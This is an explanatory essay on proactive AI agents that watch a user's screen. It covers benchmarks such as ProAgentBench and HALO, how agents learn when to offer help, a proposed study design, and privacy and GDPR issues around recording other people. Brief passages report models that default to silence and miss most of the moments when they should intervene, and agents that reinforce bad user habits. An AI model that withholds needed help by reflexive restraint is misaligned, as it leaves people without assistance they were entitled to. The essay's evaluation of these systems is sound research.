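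The users may have changed in other ways too. In a two-week study of a conversational agent, *PAIR* (2026) reports that nine participants adapted how they wrote to it, and one couldn't separate improvement in the system from her own growing skill. Similarly, after Coco suggested quiz questions to a participant who was learning new material, she started using them repeatedly, and Coco's offers came to fit this new habit. This was good for her, but some of the better fit came from her adopting what Coco offered.

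A week is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a small study of a proactive planning agent, notes that people often engage less once the novelty wears off. Novelty can't easily explain a rise in ratings during the week, since it should have helped most at the start, but ratings could still fall in the second month.

Coco's poor first day may be easier to fix. Xuan and colleagues simulated a week of daily activities for 1,000 personas and trained an assistant on the personas' preferences before it met any real user. The assistant then adapted to each person through small changes to the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses and reported more trust as it adapted. They responded to scenarios rather than interruptions to their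 own work, so the approach still needs testing in daily use.

### What Coco learned about "TODO"

The participants' records stayed private, so Shao and colleagues illustrate the learned rules with one author's week of use. By day 2, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant it should help and that technical output often meant it should stay silent. By day 5, it had learned to help when the author was filling in a "TODO" but not when the author was scrolling through or checking the whole document. By day 7, it also distinguished writing missing text, where the author welcomed help, from adding verified content, which the author preferred to do alone.

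The first rule was triggered by a word on the screen, while the later ones describe what the author was doing. A settings page would not have a switch for that distinction. But the example comes from someone who helped build Coco, and more detailed rules don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

Rules like these can also go out of date. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, an agent that gets no feedback after it acts will keep making mistakes at a steady rate if the user's preferences can change. An agent that corrects itself after the first mistake makes at most about one per change. If a user changed their mind three times over 200 restaurant bookings, it would make at most about three mistakes. The proof assumes the feedback reveals the right action. Coco's feedback is much less informative, because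 someone who dismisses "Book Olmo?" may want another restaurant, another time or no pop-ups at all.

### Preparing help while the user is busy

An agent can also use idle time to prepare help and hold it until the user needs it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who is writing code and also has an unfinished paper. The agent reviews the paper, finds that it needs an evaluation with human participants, prepares materials while the computer is idle, and suggests them the next time the user interacts with it.

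In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built ProAct, a system that does this between turns of a conversation. It predicts what the user may ask next and discards predictions with a confidence below 0.6. It scores the rest for relevance, timeliness, how much the agent still has to find out, and how much the answer would add to what it has stored. If the score is high enough, ProAct gathers the information and then shows it at once, saves it for a later reply, or stores it silently. After the friend suggests Olmo, for example, it could look up the opening hours and mention them only if the user asks about Saturday.

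In 200 simulated conversations, ProAct reduced the average number of turns needed to cover everything essential by 14.8%, from 8.11 to 6.91. A version that searched during idle time without predicting needs reduced turns by less than 1%, so the benefit came from the predictions. ProAct used about 112,000 extra tokens per conversation, or roughly 93,000 for each turn saved. Language models generated the conversations, simulated the users and evaluated the answers, and many of the needs followed predictably from earlier ones. Screen activity is less predictable, so a desktop agent would probably waste more of its preparation.

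Silent preparation could also help an agent that has learned to stay silent detect when it could have offered more. If the agent looks up Olmo's phone number and the user searches for it an hour later, the agent learns that its prediction was right without interrupting the user. Hu and colleagues didn't test this use, and it would miss needs that the user never acts on.

### Learning the wrong habits

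Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable behaviour or fit the agent too closely to a passing phase. Suppose a student accepts an offer to summarise a chapter the night before an exam. Coco would treat the click as a success and might make the offer earlier next time, before the student has tried to read the chapter. Accepting again would strengthen the rule. The clicks don't show whether the student later failed the exam or wished they had read the chapter.

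The participant with the quiz questions shows that the same process can strengthen a good habit. Coco can't tell good habits from bad ones by clicks, since both users accepted the help and came back for more. Shao and colleagues recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what an agent has learned, and several participants wanted to see more of what it had learned. A reset would be useful after a deadline or a change of job, when many rules stop applying at once. For habits, it would help more to ask users occasionally whether they want to keep getting the kind of help they got last month, because their answer may differ from what they clicked late at night.

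## Testing whether the agent helps

A click on "Help me with this" doesn't show that the user finished sooner, made fewer mistakes or would have struggled alone. Finding that out requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent hadn't offered help, and nobody can observe the same moment both ways. Benchmarks therefore use stand-ins for a real need. ProAgentBench, released in February 2026, uses the moments when people turned to an AI on their own.

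### How ProAgentBench works

Tang and colleagues recorded volunteers' computers for a month, taking a screenshot every second and logging the program and window title. Software started a new event whenever the user switched programs, which produced 28,528 events. For each event, a multimodal model examined up to six screenshots and their text, decided whether the user was using an AI tool, and copied out any questions the user had asked that tool. The model found AI use in 7,222 events (25.3%), and the benchmark treats each of these as a moment when the user needed help.

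ProAgentBench would count the user in the dinner example as needing help if they asked ChatGPT when Olmo opens, but not if they checked the restaurant's website, even though an offer of help might have been just as welcome.

The benchmark has two tasks. In "when to assist", a model receives the current screen and the last five minutes of activity, and decides whether the user needs help. In "how to assist", it picks one of 16 kinds of help, such as looking up information or writing code. It also writes the help it would give, and software measures how close that text is in meaning to the user's real question. The six models scored only 0.275 to 0.286 out of a possible 1 on this similarity measure when they answered directly.

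Tang and colleagues deliberately chose moments without a need that were similar to the moments with one, so a model couldn't score well just by staying silent while the computer was idle.

### What an agent that always interrupts would score

The share of test moments that were real needs can be worked out from the published scores. Call this share *b*, the model's recall *r* and its precision *p*. Every error is either a missed need or a false alarm, so

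1 − accuracy = *b* × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

DeepSeek-V3.2 had an accuracy of 64.4%, a recall of 81.1% and a precision of 60.8%. It therefore missed 0.189 of the positive cases and gave 0.523 false positives for each positive case. If *b* is the share of all cases that were positive, its error rate is 0.356 = *b* × (0.189 + 0.523), so *b* is 0.50. The other five models' direct answers give the same result.

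An agent that interrupted at all of these moments would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7% (2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5). The table compares the models' direct answers with two agents that don't use the screen, in percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of moments without a need at which the agent interrupts. It also comes from the published scores.

| Agent | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Right kind of help |
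|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 69.5 | 52 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3 | 55.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 | 75 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 71 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9 | 52.7 | 96.2 | 68.1 | 86 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0 | 51.6 | 97.0 | 67.4 | 91 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 94.4 | 66.1 | 91 | 35.3 |
| Always offers to look something up | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 35.1 |
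| Always silent | 50.0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

An F1 near 70% is only about three points higher than an agent would get by interrupting constantly. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy and false-alarm rate show that it has some skill, but Qwen3-VL-Plus has almost none. Looking up information accounts for 35.1% of the needs in the whole dataset. If the test set has the same mix, an agent that always guessed this need would roughly match most of the models in the last column.

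Tang and colleagues also tried having the models reason step by step, or answer several times and take a majority vote. Of the 18 combinations of model and method, 16 had an F1 between 65% and 71%. The two highest scores, both 71.3%, came from step-by-step reasoning. But the published figures for those two runs imply that 55% to 56% of the scored moments were real needs, perhaps because some answers were unreadable. An agent that always interrupted would score 71% to 72% on those moments, so neither run beat it.

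Reasoning sometimes made the decision worse. In one case, a user was browsing with several tabs open and needed nothing. The model answered correctly when asked directly, but when asked to reason first, it speculated that the user might be suffering from "information overload" and recommended help. Reasoning also took up to 22 seconds, while most models answered directly in under five.

### History, memory and real training data

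Giving the models more of the recent past helped a little. Tang and colleagues tried windows from ten seconds to ten minutes, and performance on both tasks improved gradually as the window grew. Gains in predicting the kind of help became small after five minutes.

Longer-term memory helped more, though how much depended on its form. The best form was a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, which summarized how often the user had needed help in each program and what for. It raised average accuracy on timing from 53.7% to 60.1% and on the kind of help from 31.2% to 39.6%. Retrieving a few similar past events raised timing accuracy only to 55.0%. Even with the knowledge graph, GPT-4o-mini interrupted at about two thirds of the moments when the user didn't need help.

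When the models answered directly, replacing the text from the screen with a screenshot lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54.9% to 52.5% and Qwen3-VL-Plus's from 53.0% to 50.6%. Screenshots did better than text with some kinds of memory, so it's unclear from these results which input an agent should use.

Training made the biggest difference. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 741 examples from their recordings and, separately, on 741 examples written by a language model.

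| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 57.3 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic | 62.1 | 58.3 | 86.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Real | 74.0 | 71.2 | 87.4 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 51.7 | 50.9 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Synthetic | 54.8 | 52.6 | 92.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Real | 63.5 | 60.2 | 89.5 | 72.4 |

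Training on 741 real examples cut Llama's false-alarm rate from 71% to about 42%, a large gain for so few examples. Its recall hardly changed, so it mostly learned when to stay silent.

One reason synthetic data works poorly for training agents to do this may be that language models don't reproduce the timing of real use. When Tang and colleagues had a model choose when to use AI from the same candidate moments that people had, its choices were spread almost at random. The burstiness score, which measures how clustered the choices are, was 0.787 for people and 0.166 for the model.

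But the comparison also favours real data because the real examples came from the same study as the test and followed the same labelling rule, so the model could learn when these particular students tend to open a chatbot. A fairer comparison would test both versions on people from a different study.

### When real needs are rare

In ordinary use, the base rate (the share of moments when the user wants help) is probably far below one half. Nobody knows the true figure, and it depends on how often the agent makes a decision. Suppose it is 5%, so that the user wants help in 50 of 1,000 moments and doesn't in the other 950. If DeepSeek-V3.2 kept its recall of 81.1% and its false-alarm rate of 52%, it would catch about 41 of the 50 needs and raise about 497 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 60.8% to about 7.5%.

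| Agent | Wanted offers | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Always offers | 50 | 950 | 5% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 497 | 7.5% | 81% | 14% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on real data | 44 | 398 | 10% | 87% | 18% | 60% |

An agent that made one decision a minute with DeepSeek's error rates would raise about 238 false alarms in an eight-hour day. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%.

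DeepSeek's real precision may be higher, because Tang and colleagues chose moments that were hard to tell apart from real needs. Many everyday moments, such as watching a film, are easier to classify. If including them lowered DeepSeek's overall false-alarm rate to 10%, its precision at a 5% base rate would be about 30%. Only a test on complete, unselected days can show which estimate is closer.

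Accuracy is a poor measure when users rarely need help, because an agent that never speaks can still score high. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests when an assistant should join a group conversation. In its data, the assistant should speak at only about 13% of decision points, so one that always stayed silent would be about 87% accurate.

Scores for restraint have the same weakness. *MindHelper* (2026) tested models on when to step in to support a person. Most scored between 87% and 100% on staying silent when no help was needed, but all scored below about 12% on intervening properly when it was. The high scores came mainly from a general tendency to stay silent. Training a model for proactive use doesn't guarantee a better balance. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) tested accident warnings and found that two models trained for proactive use missed 79% and 100% of the periods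 when they should have spoken.

A fair report gives the base rate first. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, along with reporting the number of false interventions per hour. Users can judge what a day with the agent would be like much better from that number than from precision. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that process live video, counts unwanted responses per minute of quiet time and separately scores 110 videos in which the assistant should say nothing. It also treats a crashed session as a failure, so an agent gets no credit for being silent because it crashed.

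### Who decides what counts as a need

Treating AI use as a sign of need captures what people did in their own work, requires no extra effort from them and records exactly when they turned to an AI. But it leaves out people who didn't realise that an AI could help, and Shao and colleagues argue that these people have the most to gain from a proactive agent. It also favours moments when the user has already decided to ask, when an offer may save only a few seconds of typing. *Proactive Service Agents*, which shares several authors with ProAgentBench, acknowledges that the benchmark uses a proxy rather than needs that users have confirmed.

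Onlookers can label moments that users never acted on, as they did for PIRA-Bench. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. Ten models had access to a simulated person's email, calendar, files and other records in 400 invented scenarios, and twenty trained annotators judged their 8,000 responses. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time. Across all ten models, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

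HALO also shows why a test should score an agent's decisions to stay silent. At 623 moments that both models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gave acceptable help 6 points more often, but its silence was acceptable 21 points less often. A test made up only of moments when help was needed would not have measured that drop.

However, each response in HALO received a single verdict, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. Pei and colleagues warn that users may disagree about borderline offers, and that the mix of needs in their scenarios doesn't show how common those needs are in real life.

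An onlooker's judgement of when to help can differ widely from the user's. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants chatted in small groups, wrote factual messages that could have helped their discussion, and marked when each message should have appeared. Outsiders then followed the same chats turn by turn and decided when to add the message. They picked a moment that at least one participant considered ideal in 23.7% of cases, compared with 19.0% for AI models and 3.7% for random choice.

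The outsiders and models had difficulty in large part because they couldn't know what came next. When the models could see the whole conversation, their score rose to 57.8%. A benchmark that shows a model what happened after the moment of decision will therefore make it look much better than it would be in use.

The participants didn't agree with one another on the ideal moment either. One person's choice matched another's only 40.6% of the time, but it fell within the other's acceptable window 76.1% of the time. It therefore makes sense to score an offer by whether it arrives within a window rather than at an exact moment. The study also tested only when to speak, since participants rejected a message outright in just 44 of 1,091 judgements.

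The user's own judgement is the best label available for a personal agent, but it is flawed because people give it after they know how things turned out. A user who remembers that Olmo was full on Saturday may say they would have welcomed an offer on Tuesday to book, even though it would have annoyed them at the time.

### Simulated users and model judges

Simulated users let a team run thousands of tests without recording anyone. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) uses simulated users who move through simulated apps screen by screen, and the agent's actions change what is in those apps. The tests can therefore cover the whole process, from observing to carrying out a task, and show the consequences of a mistake such as a wrong booking. This is a good way to find crashes, unauthorised actions and false claims of success before real people are involved.

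Simulating users is a bad way to find out whether people would want an agent's help. *OSWorld-Persona*'s labels, for example, come from a model's predictions of what invented users would prefer. The timing of the simulated behaviour in ProAgentBench was unrealistic even when the candidate moments were real. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used a benchmark of customer-service tasks, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of agents.

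Model judges raise a similar problem. They are useful for checking whether "book a table at Olmo" and "reserve Olmo for two" mean the same thing, but they have no direct evidence of whether the user wanted to be interrupted. If the judge and the agent are both biased towards offering help, the bias won't show in the score. A team that uses a judge should compare a sample of its judgments with the users' own, then repeat the scoring with a different model as the judge to see whether the ranking changes.

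### Acceptance and time saved

Suppose one agent makes 40 offers a day and the user accepts 24. Each accepted offer saves a minute, and every offer takes 20 seconds to read and deal with. The agent saves 24 minutes but takes up about 13, for a net gain of about 11. A second agent makes 4 offers a day and the user accepts 2, each of which saves 10 minutes. Its net gain is almost 19 minutes, even though its acceptance rate is lower (50% compared with 60%).

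A test of time saved also has to compare the agent's help with what the user would have done without it. If booking the table would take the user two minutes and checking the agent's offer takes one, the offer saves one minute, however gladly the user accepts it. *Proactive Service Agents* adds that a high acceptance rate can come from persuasive defaults or from users who are easy to please.

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) found that writers most often ignored suggestions, which let them keep writing. They liked suggestions at the edge of the screen because these were easy to ignore. Counting every ignored suggestion as a false alarm would therefore be too harsh, but counting none would miss the distraction they cause. A better measure is how long people take to return to their work after a suggestion.

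Questionnaires can't replace these measurements, because stated preferences only partly predict what people choose, as Lai and colleagues found.

Most studies with real users have been too short and relied too heavily on sympathetic participants to show lasting benefit. The 20 people who rated *ProAgent*'s help had also supplied its data, and 90% of them had never used a proactive assistant before, so goodwill and novelty could both have raised the ratings. Shaikh and colleagues tested Gumbo on five people with personal links to the team, and Coco's trial lasted a week. Of the 13 benchmarks and studies reviewed in *Proactive Service Agents*, 11 measured no outcomes for people, and none followed individuals over the long term.

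### A test that a team could run

A team can test a desktop agent with about 30 people who do different kinds of work and don't know the team. Before the test starts, the team should write down what counts as a decision moment, for example every minute of active use plus every sent message or saved file. It should also choose the main outcome and the smallest benefit that would justify turning the agent on.

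For the first two weeks, the agent records the offers it would have made but doesn't show them. At the end of each day, participants review a few moments, see the offer the agent had prepared for each, and say whether they would have wanted it then. They can also answer "not sure". The review should include moments when the agent would have stayed silent, because the team can't estimate recall without them.

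The sample needs weighting because participants review every offer but only some of the other moments. Suppose the agent would have made an offer at 100 of 2,000 moments. Participants review all 100 offers and want 40 of them. They also review 200 of the other 1,900 moments and would have wanted help at 6. Scaled up to all 1,900, those 6 represent about 57 missed needs, so recall is 40 ÷ (40 + 57), or 41%. Without weighting, it would appear to be 40 ÷ 46, or 87%.

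Purely random sampling would be simpler but would take a lot of reviewing. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a team would have to find roughly 60 moments when the user really needed help. If 5% of all moments are like this, the team would have to review about 1,200.

The team can then score the real agent and four baselines on the same record. The first baseline never offers help, so it has no false alarms and zero recall. The second always offers help, so it has full recall and its precision equals the base rate. The third makes offers at random, as often as the real agent does, and the fourth follows a simple rule, such as offering help only in programs where the user often asks for it. If the real agent can't clearly beat all four, the team should stop there. The team should also try several thresholds for offering help and report the number of wanted offers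 per day and false alarms per hour at each.

The next stage measures benefit. Every participant uses three versions for two weeks each, in random order:

1. The silent version helps only on request.
2. The always-offer version keeps its best current suggestion in a small panel at the edge of the screen and never pops up.
3. The proactive version decides when to make an offer.

All three should use the same model to prepare the help, so that they differ only in when and how they offer it. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) similarly isolated timing by training only the model that decides when to step in and keeping the model that does the work fixed. This training raised F1 by 11.94 points when the instructions named the goal of the help and by 4.73 points when they gave only general responsibilities.

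The main outcome could be how long people take to finish comparable tasks, including time spent reading, correcting and rejecting the agent's offers. The team should also record errors, how quickly people return to interrupted work, and how often they undo what the agent did. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) recommends testing whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while continuing what they were doing. To test this safely, the team could plant a few harmless mistakes, such as a draft booking for the wrong day, after telling participants at the start that this may happen.

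During the proactive weeks, the agent can also randomly show or withhold each offer, with equal probability. This is a micro-randomised trial, one of the designs that *Proactive Service Agents* suggests. If tasks take an average of 5.2 minutes after a shown offer and 6.0 minutes after a withheld one, the offers save 0.8 minutes each on average, including the unwanted ones. But one offer can affect how the user responds to the next, since a user irritated by an offer at 10:00 may ignore a good one at 10:15. Comparing whole weeks is therefore still necessary.

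Recording the coin's probability lets the team estimate how a later version would have done on the same moments:

estimated value = (1/*N*) × Σ [π(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*) ÷ μ(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*)] × *Rᵢ*

*N* is the number of recorded moments, *a* is what the agent did, *h* is the activity before it, and *R* is the outcome, such as minutes saved. μ is the probability that the tested agent would do *a*, and π is the probability that the new version would. With a fair coin, μ is 0.5, so a moment's outcome counts double if the new version would certainly have made the same choice and counts as zero if it would have chosen differently. The method can't evaluate offers that the tested agent never made, and this simple form ignores effects on later moments.

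After the six weeks, participants choose which version to keep, and the team checks again three months later. The team should compare the time saved as well as how many people still have the agent on, because some people will keep a pleasant agent that saves them no time, and others will turn off a useful one that irritates them.

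## What the record reveals, and about whom

A six-week test of a desktop agent with 30 participants would leave the team with a detailed record of their lives, including messages from people who had never heard of the test. In everyday use, an agent builds the same kind of record for as long as it stays on.

### What adds up over weeks

Some of what a recorder captures is sensitive in itself. Computer History leaves out password fields that show dots, but a Wi-Fi password that a friend sends in a chat looks like any other text.

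Other sensitive facts emerge only when many observations are put together. Suppose 10% of a company's staff are looking for another job, and an agent observes five signs that someone might be, such as an updated CV or a visit to a salary comparison site. Each sign is twice as common among people who are looking as among people who aren't. One sign raises the probability from 10% to 18%. If the signs are independent, all five raise it to 78%, even though the person hasn't written anywhere on the computer that they want to leave. In practice the signs often share a cause. Someone helping a partner find work might show all five, so the agent should be less than 78% sure.

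GUM, the user model built by Shaikh and colleagues, made inferences of this kind. It concluded from emails about food deliveries that one participant valued convenience and would pay for it. It inferred from a few days of screen activity that one person was unhappy at work, another might be stressed by unread emails, and a third was struggling to fix bugs in a research project. All three said GUM was right. A participant in the email study said one proposition wasn't wrong, but "it feels kind of weird seeing this in writing".

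Such inferences can also improve the help. When Gumbo looked for a suit for Shaikh to rent, it kept to his budget because the GUM included an inference that he needed to save money. But a sentence such as "is unhappy with their job" is much easier to search for, copy and forward than the thousands of screenshots behind it. About a fifth of the propositions sampled in the screen study were false, and these are just as easy to forward as the true ones.

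Shaikh and colleagues found that the uncomfortably accurate propositions often had low confidence scores. An app that showed users only its high-confidence propositions could hide the ones they would most want to check.

### The friend who never agreed

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of its setting. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but telling the patient's employer would break the norm, even though the information is the same.

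Suppose the friend who suggests dinner at Olmo adds, "I need cheering up, the new antidepressants aren't working yet." The friend is now both the sender and the person the information is about. The table shows where the message might go next.

| Flow | What the friend would probably expect |
|---|---|
| The user reads the message and keeps it on the phone | This is how chats work |
| An agent on the user's computer sets a reminder for Saturday at seven | Much like writing the dinner in a diary |
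| An agent stores "friend takes antidepressants" in its user model | The friend told a person, not an archive |
| A company's server receives the whole chat and summarises it | Few people would expect this without a warning |
| The user's employer can search the summary | A clear breach of confidence |

If most people used such agents, the friend might come to assume that one was processing every chat. That wouldn't necessarily make the practice acceptable, because Nissenbaum also asks whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of its setting. If friends stopped confiding in each other by text because they expected agents to keep a record, their chats would serve the friendship less well.

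People who appear on someone else's screen can do little to protect themselves. Suppose someone is in a group chat with five other people, each with an independent 20% chance of running a recorder. The chance that at least one of the five is recording is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The person being recorded can't tell who is recording, pause the recorder, or correct what it stores.

OpenAI leaves this problem to the user. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe*, the company tells users to turn off Computer History when communicating with others, unless those others have given express consent beforehand. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI also suggests pausing it or excluding apps that contain sensitive health, financial or personal information. OpenAI similarly warned Chronicle users not to record meetings or communications without consent.

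The user can follow this advice on a scheduled call by asking everyone at the start. It is much harder to follow in a text chat, because the user would need the friend's consent before the friend writes. The only reliable way to follow it is to exclude every messaging and email app.

An assistant can also get access to messages without recording the screen. On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's conversations in Apple's Messages app. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each message and its recipients before sending. This protects the user's contacts from unwanted messages, but they have no say in whether ChatGPT reads their past conversations with the user.

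### GUM's privacy filter

Shaikh and colleagues tried to build contextual integrity into GUM. Their Audit module checks each new observation before GUM turns it into propositions. It first retrieves what GUM already believes about the user's habits of sharing information. A language model then answers five questions, which the team based on Nissenbaum's work:

1. Is the user disclosing any new information?
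2. What type of data is it?
3. Who is it mainly about?
4. Who is the recipient?
5. Should the data go to the model?

In the team's example, a professor often discusses course materials with colleagues but talks about money only with his spouse. When he types his banking password into a website, the module retrieves these habits, identifies the recipient as an AI model, and blocks the observation. It would allow a work email about a conference.

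The friend's message is a harder case. It contains new information about a dinner and the friend's health, and the recipient is again an AI model. The answer to the fifth question depends on what GUM has observed before. If the user and the friend often discuss health, the module may treat the message as normal and let it through.

The questions are also written as if the user were disclosing the information, although here the friend did. None of them covers the terms on which the friend shared it. A developer could add a question about those terms and let the filter remove only part of an observation. In the paper's example, the module blocks the whole update. If it did so here, GUM would lose the information about the dinner as well as the mention of antidepressants.

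The team tested the filter in its email study, where the 18 participants could decline to rate any proposition that violated their privacy preferences. They declined to rate 7 of the 180 propositions from the full GUM (3.9%), and two people accounted for five of the seven. One was surprised that GUM had named some of their friends. The other complained that GUM had inferred their interests from a phishing email, which is a problem of accuracy as much as privacy.

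Participants also reviewed GUM's descriptions of what they shared and with whom, such as an email address given to a scheduling service. They rated the best descriptions an average of 6.06 out of 7 for accuracy, and 11 of the 18 preferred the full system's. The team found no credit card numbers, phone numbers or addresses copied word for word into the propositions.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that GUMs generally respect contextual integrity, though they call the seven violations "a non-negligible number". At the same rate, a user model with 1,000 propositions would contain about 39 that the user didn't want there.

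The test doesn't show how much the filter helped, because the team didn't report how many propositions people would have flagged without it. If the number had been 20, the filter would have prevented about two thirds of the violations, but if it had been 7, it would have prevented none. The test also didn't measure how much harmless and useful information the filter blocked. The participants judged the propositions by their own preferences, not those of the friends GUM named.

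A filter of this kind also acts only after a model has transcribed the screen, and the Audit module needs its own model to check the transcription. The module can keep the friend's illness out of the lasting record, but if either model runs on a company's server, the company has already received the message.

### Looking something up is not permission to store it

P1, a participant in the screen study, was uncomfortable that Gumbo had made and saved inferences about sensitive topics. The Audit module had treated the inferences as acceptable to store because P1 viewed these topics and discussed them with other people. P1 argued that GUM's standards should be stricter than the user's behaviour implies, and that users should be able to audit the Audit module itself.

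P1 was right, and contextual integrity explains why. Telling a friend about an illness shows that the friend is an acceptable recipient. It is weak evidence that a permanent archive would be acceptable too, since the recipient and terms are different. Viewing information is even weaker evidence, because people often look up a symptom when they don't want to discuss it with anyone.

A safer filter would block subjects such as health, sex, religion and debt unless the user had explicitly allowed them. The agent would miss some chances to help, but the user could still ask for help with these subjects. The filter could log its decisions for the audit that P1 wanted. Each entry should contain only the time, the app, the general subject and the decision, because a full log would store the information the filter was meant to block.

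### How people got used to it

Participants in the screen study had to trust the researchers before they would take part. P4 told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Participants also cared that their GUMs ran on models the team hosted itself. Their willingness to take part is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to the same software from a company they didn't know.

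Some participants soon became less cautious. P2 found Gumbo intimidating at first and wondered whether to be careful about what they said, but stopped worrying after a day. P1 and P2 sometimes forgot that it was processing their activity until they went back to the list of propositions. P3 remained aware of it throughout and found it "kind of scary" how much it inferred. P5 had no reservations at any point.

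Several participants who had worried about privacy at the start later offered GUM more data. The two who wanted to keep Gumbo after the study thought of more things to give it. Shaikh and colleagues connect this to the privacy paradox, the observation that people say they care about privacy but give it up for a benefit. They expect more data to improve the suggestions, which will encourage people to share still more.

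This may be a reasonable choice, since the participants had learned what the assistant could do for them. But in four days with Gumbo they had experienced only the benefits, and a harm such as a leak might come only after years of use. The people who appeared in the extra data also took on some of the risk, without getting any benefit.

Companies also have evidence that people tire of giving permission. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to ChatGPT's health feature, so that ChatGPT can use the connected data when relevant without asking each time. The company explained that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen this setting. That is a fair reason to offer the option, but new users who never open the settings will have it turned on without choosing it. In November, OpenAI extended the feature to dots, its always-on agents, which can suggest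 preventive care based on a user's medical records.

Consent given at installation covers only what the user can imagine then. An agent could renew that consent by showing the user its most sensitive inferences once a month and asking whether to keep them. The list of propositions was a better reminder for P1 and P2 than anything on the screen.

### Where the household exemption ends

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both the friend's message and what an agent infers from it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that personal data is any information about a living person who is or could be identified. Processing includes recording, storing, consulting and combining such data. The commission leads the EU's supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in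 Ireland.

Article 2 of the GDPR exempts what individuals do in the course of "a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the law's explanatory introduction, gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. So someone who keeps a record of the dinner chat on their own computer to remember the date is probably exempt.

In the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the public street. A chat is closer to ordinary correspondence, since the friend chose to send the message to the user. But the exemption doesn't cover professional activity, so if the same recorder captures a client's emails, the user or the user's employer has to comply with the GDPR.

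The exemption also doesn't cover the company behind the agent, because under Recital 18 the law still applies to those who provide the means for processing data in household activities. When Computer History sends event files to OpenAI's servers for summarising, OpenAI has to comply even if the user is exempt. A developer whose software runs entirely on the user's machine, and who never receives the data, is probably not processing it. Local processing can therefore reduce the developer's legal duties as well as the user's exposure.

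For anyone the law covers, Article 5 requires data minimisation, which means personal data must be relevant and limited to what is necessary for the stated purpose. To book a table at Olmo, an agent needs the restaurant, the day, the time and the number of people, but not the information about antidepressants.

A proactive agent makes this rule hard to apply because it records first and finds a purpose later. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that as agents of any kind become more autonomous, it gets harder to specify fully what a user wants them to do. If the purpose is "help with anything", almost any data could seem necessary. A developer would find it easier to justify collecting data for narrower purposes, such as "remember appointments", each with its own list of apps and deletion date.

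Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Information about the friend's antidepressants clearly falls under it. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly, so an agent's inference about someone's health could count even if nobody had mentioned an illness. Debt and unhappiness at work aren't on the list, so developers who protect only the legal categories will leave out some of GUM's inferences that many people would mind having exposed just as much.

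### Recording calls and monitoring staff

Separate laws cover the recording of conversations, and they vary by place. US federal law generally allows someone to record a call if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without authority is a crime. OpenAI's advice to get everyone's express consent is stricter than US federal law but sensible for anyone whose calls cross borders.

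Computer History records no sound, so most of these rules matter more for the assistant Altman described, which would record every call. The Meetings plugin, which OpenAI released in September 2026, falls between the two. It takes notes on what people say and deletes the audio once the notes are ready. Deletion limits what a thief could find later, but the other people may still not have agreed to be recorded. They may also object more to a searchable list of their promises than to a sound file that nobody would play back.

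European regulators hold that employees can rarely consent freely, because refusing might harm them. An employer therefore usually needs a legal basis other than consent, monitoring that is proportionate to its purpose, and clear notice to staff. Computer History's separate opt-in for each employee is a useful protection, but it doesn't relieve the employer of these duties.

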